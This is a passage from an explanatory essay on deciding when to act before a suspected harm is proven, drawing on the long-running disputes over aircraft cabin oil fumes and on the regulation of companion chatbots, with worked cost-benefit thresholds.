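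The same approach would be easier with a chatbot, because a company can change the chatbot's behaviour without exposing anyone to oil. Suppose critics believe a warmer style makes users dependent, and the company believes it comforts them. They could agree to randomly assign consenting users to the warm version or a plainer one for three months, then measure loneliness, time spent with other people and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Before the trial, they would write down how large a difference would make the company change the style and how small a difference would make the critics drop the claim. An outside group would hold the data and publish the result whatever it was.

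## When to act before the cause is settled

A good trial of a chatbot can take months, and the argument over cabin air has lasted for decades. Airlines, AI companies and regulators have to decide what to do in the meantime. If they wait for proof before changing anything, people remain exposed to the possible harm.

### A known oil leak on the way to Melbourne

On the night of 10 July 1997, the captain of a BAe 146 freighter smelled strong oil fumes while descending into Melbourne. He became confused and dizzy, and handed control to his co-pilot, who had smelled nothing. A third pilot in the cockpit felt nauseous. According to the Australian Senate's *Air Safety and Cabin Air Quality in the BAe 146 Aircraft* (2000), the aircraft's log had shown an oil leak from one of the four engines since 17 June. Mechanics had blamed a failing seal and cleared the aircraft to keep flying until the company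 found a convenient time to repair it.

The experts disagreed about what had happened. Accident investigators saw a possible safety deficiency in the aircraft, while a doctor told the Senate's inquiry that the captain might have panicked and breathed too fast. The manufacturer, British Aerospace, argued that the incident would not have occurred if the operator had followed its procedures for the known defect.

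After landing, the crew shut off the air supply from the leaking engine, which they could do without settling any of this, and flew the rest of their schedule without incident. One uneventful night doesn't prove that the leak had made the captain ill, but the precaution had almost no downside.

### Two inquiries in 2000

The Senate committee had evidence of more than 700 fume incidents on BAe 146s in Australia over 15 years. The airline Ansett estimated that fumes affected 1 in 131 flights, or about 7,600 per million, far above any estimate for US airlines. But the BAe 146 was notorious for its smells, and Ansett had set up a programme for crews to record them. About 20 crew members described symptoms to the committee, and a court in New South Wales had awarded a flight attendant compensation because fumes had aggravated an existing illness.

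Some evidence also pointed against harm. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, said chemical analysis had "proved conclusively" that nothing in the cabin was harmful, although the airlines had done the testing. Around 140 Ansett crew members had received medical exemptions from flying on the BAe 146, some only as a precaution. Ansett reported that nearly 80% of the exempt flight attendants later returned to the aircraft without ill effects.

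The committee recommended compulsory modifications to the aircraft, air tests during fume events, medical research and a review of failed compensation claims. The evidence of leaks was enough to justify the modifications, but it was weaker support for the recommendation that officials consider adding aerotoxic syndrome to the codes used in compensation cases. The committee also wanted better filters for recirculated air, but these would have done little about oil vapour because, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out, they catch particles but not gases.

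A House of Lords committee reached a more reassuring conclusion the same year. Its chair, Baroness Wilcox, told the House of Lords (2001) that the main worry about contamination had been ToCP, the most studied form of the oil additive TCP. The committee had found that even if an engine lost its oil into the air supply, ToCP would stay within safety limits and the oily vapour would be impossible to miss. European researchers later found raised but low concentrations of TCP on three flights with no reported smell.

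The inquiries differed partly because they covered different questions. The Senate committee examined the BAe 146, a type of aircraft with a record of leaks and sick crew. The Lords examined air travel as a whole and considered blood clots from sitting still a more important risk. Both could have been right, since the BAe 146 might have needed repairs even if ToCP was harmless at those doses.

The Australian government took 20 months to respond to the Senate's report, according to dates from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. In November 2002 CASA ordered operators to inspect the aircraft's air ducts for contamination regularly and after any cabin air event (ATSB's *British Aerospace Plc BAe 146-300, VH-NJL*). CASA could order these inspections without anyone deciding whether the fumes caused lasting illness.

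The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject in 2007 in its *Select Committee on Science and Technology First Report*. It agreed with the UK's Committee on Toxicity that the link was unproven and called for research to settle the matter as a high priority. The Committee on Toxicity was still examining the question 15 years later, in *Aircraft cabin air organophosphate exposure* (2022). Meanwhile, according to the Civil Aviation Authority, UK airlines must report within 72 hours anything that endangered people on board or could have.

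The authority's view that lasting illness is unlikely but possible fits the evidence, but an airline can't decide what to do from that alone. A 10% chance of serious illness could justify a cheap repair but not the redesign of every engine.

### Three American laws

Congress has repeatedly responded to complaints about cabin air by ordering research:

| Law | What it called for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
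| 2012 | Research into equipment to clean and monitor bleed air | An FAA report to Congress in 2013 |
| 2018 | A study of contaminants, health effects, warning sensors and prevention, with a report within 18 months | An interim report in 2020 and sensor tests in 2022 and 2023 |
| 2024 | A standard system for airline employees to report fumes, and a study by the National Academies | Members of Congress were still pressing for the reporting system in September 2025; the study was under way in 2026 |

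The 2018 study started late because Congress had assigned it to a university partnership that had dissolved in 2014. The FAA (2020) told Congress that it had signed a new contract with the universities in July 2020, about three months after the full report was due. It expected the study to take up to 54 months and cost between $750,000 and $1.4 million.

None of the three laws required airlines to install sensors. The 2024 law allows the FAA to make rules on detectors, crew training and airlines' responses to fumes, but doesn't require it to. Members of Congress (2025) asked the FAA to create a reporting system for passengers, which the law did not include.

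European regulators have not required cabin air sensors either. According to Residual Research's *Minor Comfort Issue*, an anonymous article highly critical of Airbus and regulators, EASA ended its work on a cabin air rule in 2012 because there was too little scientific consensus. That may justify not setting a limit for oil fumes, but it is a poor reason not to measure them, because the lack of measurements is one of the main causes of the disagreement.

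Sensors that sounded an alarm in the cockpit could lead some pilots to divert flights for no reason. Suppose oil reaches the cabin on 33 of every million flights, the FAA's upper figure, and a sensor gives a false alarm on 1 flight in 1,000. Pilots would get about 1,000 false alarms for every 33 real ones. A sensor that only stored its readings for mechanics and researchers would avoid this problem.

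### The inquiries of 2026

The National Academies committee is reviewing how often fume events happen, what causes them, which contaminants they involve and how they affect health. It will also examine the FAA's report on whether sensors are practical. Two of its provisional members held stock and retirement benefits from their former employers, Boeing and GE Aerospace. The Academies disclosed these conflicts and called them unavoidable because they could find nobody else with the same experience.

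British MPs and peers have set up a less formal inquiry. *MPs Launch Inquiry into Cabin Air Safety* (Gordon, 2026) describes its first two sessions. Passengers and crew spoke about their symptoms in the first. In the second, technical experts, including members of the campaign group Global Cabin Air Quality Executive, discussed how oil gets into cabins and how to detect it. The MPs and peers planned to hear from regulators, manufacturers and airlines later, and to present their findings at a conference in September 2026.

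After more than seven years of work, the European standards body CEN published a technical report on preventing fumes through better design, maintenance and operation. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *Airline industry and EASA must implement new cabin air safety standards* calls on the industry to adopt the report's recommendations immediately. Although the title refers to standards, CEN technical reports are only advisory.

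### Fixing the leaks while the illness is disputed

Delta told CBS News in 2025 that it had been replacing the auxiliary power units on its A320s. Residual Research puts the fleet at 321 aircraft and the cost at $75 million to more than $360 million, or roughly $230,000 to $1.1 million per aircraft. Even $75 million is more than 50 times what the FAA expected to spend on its study.

Even if cabin fumes never cause lasting illness, an airline can have good reasons to stop them. Fumes delay flights, send crews to hospital and keep mechanics searching for leaks. They can also impair a pilot during a landing, which is dangerous whether the cause is poisoning or panic. According to Residual Research, easyJet cited the cost of delays when it fitted cabin air filters to its A320s in 2017.

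Replacing the power unit may not solve the whole problem. On the A320 that later flew to Dublin, crews still smelled fumes after mechanics had replaced the unit once. Residual Research reports that an internal Airbus programme traced 88% of fume events involving the unit to contaminants it drew in from outside, and 12% to leaks inside it. If that is right, a new unit could still draw in oil spilled near the inlet on the aircraft's belly.

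Airbus's plan to move the inlet to the top of the aircraft addresses that problem, but only on newly built aircraft. Residual Research says there is no programme to modify the roughly 10,000 A320s already in service. Moving the inlet on a finished aircraft probably costs much more than building it in a different place, so Airbus could reasonably decide to change only new aircraft. Even so, most crews would still fly on the old design for years.

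### One pilot's claim in Oregon

Andrew Myers, the JetBlue pilot who collapsed after an engine test in January 2017, won a compensation claim in Oregon on 31 July 2020. The Oregon Workers' Compensation Board's *Opinion and Order* found that toxic fumes had been a material contributing cause of his brain injury. Regulators and most official reviews have not recognised aerotoxic syndrome, and *Health risk assessment of exposure to TriCresyl Phosphates (TCPs) in aircraft* (2014) concluded that it did not meet the criteria for an occupational disease. These positions can coexist because they answer different questions:

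| | Myers's claim | Scientific reviews of aerotoxic syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this exposure contribute materially to this pilot's illness? | Does cabin air cause a recognisable lasting illness? |
| Exposure | JetBlue had already accepted that he inhaled toxic fumes | Researchers have to measure or estimate it |
| Standard | More likely than not | Consistent evidence from good studies |
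| If data are missing | The judge still has to decide | Reviewers can ask for more research |

The judge had to choose between medical opinions that he described as at times "diametrically opposed" (quoted in The Nugget, a local newspaper, 2020). A psychologist who examined Myers for the insurer had found a serious cognitive disorder and attributed it to the fumes. The judge gave more weight to doctors who had treated or examined Myers than to JetBlue's two toxicologists, who had never examined him. He also ruled that Myers did not have to prove the exact dose. Almost no crew member could win if that were required, because airliners carry no instruments to measure the dose.

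The decision is more convincing about Myers than about crews in general. A doctor who sees a patient every month is well placed to judge whether he is ill, but not what was in the air he breathed. The judge also accepted that the evidence met eight of Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints, a contested count that Michaelis, who testified for Myers, had already reached with colleagues.

Statistics about groups can also give a different answer from evidence about one person. If all a court knows is that an exposed person is ill, the chance that the exposure was responsible is:

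probability = (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio

The exposure therefore has to more than double the risk before it becomes the more likely explanation. The upper limit in Klerlein and Dubiez's later study of crews was a ratio of 1.25, which gives only a 20% probability that the exposure was the cause. But besides his membership of an exposed group, Myers's case rested on an accepted exposure, a sudden change in health and abnormal test results.

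The ruling came from a single administrative law judge in the hearings division of Oregon's compensation board, though people often describe it as a decision by the board itself. JetBlue asked the board to review it and then withdrew the appeal in a settlement, according to the Oregon Workers' Compensation Division's *In re Comp. of Myers* (2021). The board therefore never reviewed the judge's reasoning. JetBlue accepted the conditions and agreed to pay $175,000 in legal fees, plus costs.

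Suing a manufacturer is harder, because the claimant usually has to show that a faulty design or a missing warning caused the injury. A United Airlines flight attendant sought $30 million from Airbus in April 2025 but dropped the case in July, after Airbus argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and the claims were too vague. Berg (2026) reports in *'Dirty Little Secret'* that Airbus faced another lawsuit over cabin air in January 2026. A withdrawn case is not evidence of whether fumes make people ill. A successful case compensates for past harm, but it reduces exposure only if it leads a company to change something.

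### How likely is likely enough?

A regulator doesn't have to believe that a product is probably harmful before acting. If a measure prevents some of a suspected harm, its expected benefit is the probability that the product causes the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm and the share prevented. The measure is worthwhile if that benefit exceeds its cost, which gives a simple rule:

act if the probability of a causal link > cost ÷ (harm × share prevented)

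"Harm" here means the total harm if the link is real. "Cost" includes what users lose as well as what the company spends.

Suppose a chatbot would do $100 million of harm a year if it really makes people dependent. The company could stop sending messages that urge users to come back, or withdraw the chatbot. Withdrawal would prevent only 90% of the harm because some users would switch to a competitor.

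| | Stop the messages | Withdraw the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1 million | $63 million |
| Share of harm prevented | 20% | 90% |
| Calculation | 1 ÷ (100 × 0.2) | 63 ÷ (100 × 0.9) |
| Probability needed | 5% | 70% |

The company and a critic should both support stopping the messages, even if the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot causes dependence and the critic thinks the chance is 80%.

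Once the messages have stopped, withdrawal would prevent another $70 million of harm at an extra cost of $62 million. The probability needed to justify withdrawal therefore rises from 70% to 89%, so even the critic should now oppose it.

We can use the same numbers to estimate what research is worth. Suppose the company has stopped the messages and everyone agrees that the probability of a link is 30%. If a study proved the link, withdrawing the chatbot would bring a net gain of $8 million a year. If it disproved the link, the company could restore the messages and save $1 million a year. The expected value of knowing the answer is (0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 1), or $3.1 million for each year the answer stays useful.

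Some measures have benefits that don't depend on the disputed link, and these can be subtracted from the cost:

probability needed = (cost − certain benefit) ÷ (harm × share prevented)

Suppose a repair costs an airline $20 million a year and would prevent half of the $100 million in lasting illness that fumes may cause. On those figures alone, the airline should make the repair only if the probability that fumes cause lasting illness is above 40%. If the repair also saves $15 million in delays, that threshold falls to 10%. If it saves more than $20 million, the airline should make the repair even if it is certain that fumes never cause lasting illness. This may be why Delta could act while the medical dispute continued.

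The rule can lead to the wrong decision if the estimates put into it are wrong. If the chatbot's possible harm were $10 million instead of $100 million, stopping the messages would require a probability of 50%, not 5%. A total in dollars also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Regulators could publish a range for each estimate and start with measures that remain worthwhile under unfavourable assumptions.

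### From keeping records to restricting a product

Official responses don't have to jump from doing nothing to a ban. They can form a ladder, with stronger evidence needed for the more costly steps:

| Response | When it is justified | Cabin air | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Someone reports a plausible harm | Log every smell, with the aircraft and flight | Log complaints with the model version |
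| Investigate | Reports form an unusual pattern | Look for a leak on an aircraft with repeated smells | Ask the company for its internal research |
| Measure | Missing data prevent a conclusion | Fit sensors that store their readings | Survey random samples of users |
| Warn | People can use the information to protect themselves | Tell crews when to use oxygen | Tell users about signs of dependence |
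| Change the default | The probability passes a low threshold | Move the air inlet on new aircraft | Turn on reminders to take a break |
| Restrict | The probability passes a high threshold, or the danger is immediate | Keep an aircraft with a known leak on the ground | Bar children from a product |

Regulators can skip steps when they escalate. An oil leak that could incapacitate a pilot on the next flight justifies grounding that aircraft before anyone has studied the long-term effects. Regulators should also be able to reverse a measure. Ansett's exemptions were reversible, since worried crew members could avoid the BAe 146 and return to it later.

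A review date makes that easier. If a regulator orders a warning for two years and says in advance what evidence would extend it, the company has a reason to produce the evidence. Without a review date, a weak precaution can become permanent because nobody wants to take responsibility for removing it.

### When a precaution does harm

The argument for acting early is strongest when the harm is permanent or the company controls the evidence. A diffuse harm may never be proven. A company can always ask for another study, and its users bear most of the risk while the company waits.

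But precautions can do more harm than good even when the danger is real. Sitting still for long periods can cause blood clots, and one survey found that a fifth of long-haul passengers had taken aspirin for a flight or planned to. A cardiologist told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that about 24,000 people would have to take aspirin to prevent one clot, while it would harm about 1 in 17,000. At those rates, giving it to a million passengers would prevent about 42 clots and harm about 59 people. The cause of the clots was much better established than the effects of cabin fumes, but aspirin was still probably worse than nothing for the average traveller.

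Warnings can also cause the symptoms they describe, through the nocebo effect. Suppose a warning about a chatbot makes 200 people ill with worry but, if the chatbot is dangerous, protects 1,000 people from an equally serious illness. The warning should do more good than harm only if the probability that the chatbot is dangerous is above 20%. A warning that explains what to do, without a long list of frightening symptoms, might make fewer people ill and so lower that threshold.

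Restrictions can also take away real benefits. Regulators should assess that loss as carefully as the suspected harm, but they should check companies' estimates of how much their users would suffer.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers several steps of the ladder at once:

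- **Record:** From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.
- **Warn:** Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- **Change the default:** Users whom the operator knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
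- **Restrict:** An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. They have to show that the violation injured them, but they don't have to wait for scientists to agree on whether companion chatbots are harmful in general.

The break reminder imposes little burden, but if hardly anyone stops after seeing it, it prevents almost no harm and isn't justified, however likely it is that the product causes harm. It would also miss most ordinary use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. It may still help the few teenagers who talk to a companion all evening, and they may be the ones most at risk. Making the reminder automatic is sensible, because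 only about two in a thousand teenagers used Instagram's version when they had to turn it on themselves.

The annual reports required by SB 243 will be hard to interpret, because referrals can rise when a company gains users or gets better at detecting suicidal messages. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have, or to report on loneliness or dependence.

### What the federal agencies can see

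In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for negative effects on children and teenagers, before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC can demand such information for a study without first accusing a company of breaking the law, so it can investigate a contested harm early. It may also obtain internal research that outside scientists can't.

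The main risk is delay. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. If the chatbot study took as long, many of the products it described would be very different by the time it was published. Publishing basic figures, such as hours of use by age, as they came in would make the study much more useful.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a narrower role, regulating products intended to diagnose or treat illness. In November 2025, its advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may have to show that it is safe and effective. A company that makes no medical claims and sells a similar chatbot as a friend generally doesn't, even if many depressed people use it in the same way and it could carry the same risks.

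Operators could collect some of the missing evidence while complying with SB 243. The law requires reminders at least every three hours, so an operator could, with parents' consent, randomly assign teenagers to get them every hour or every three hours. A survey some weeks later could compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends. If the hourly reminders made no difference, California would have reason to try something else.
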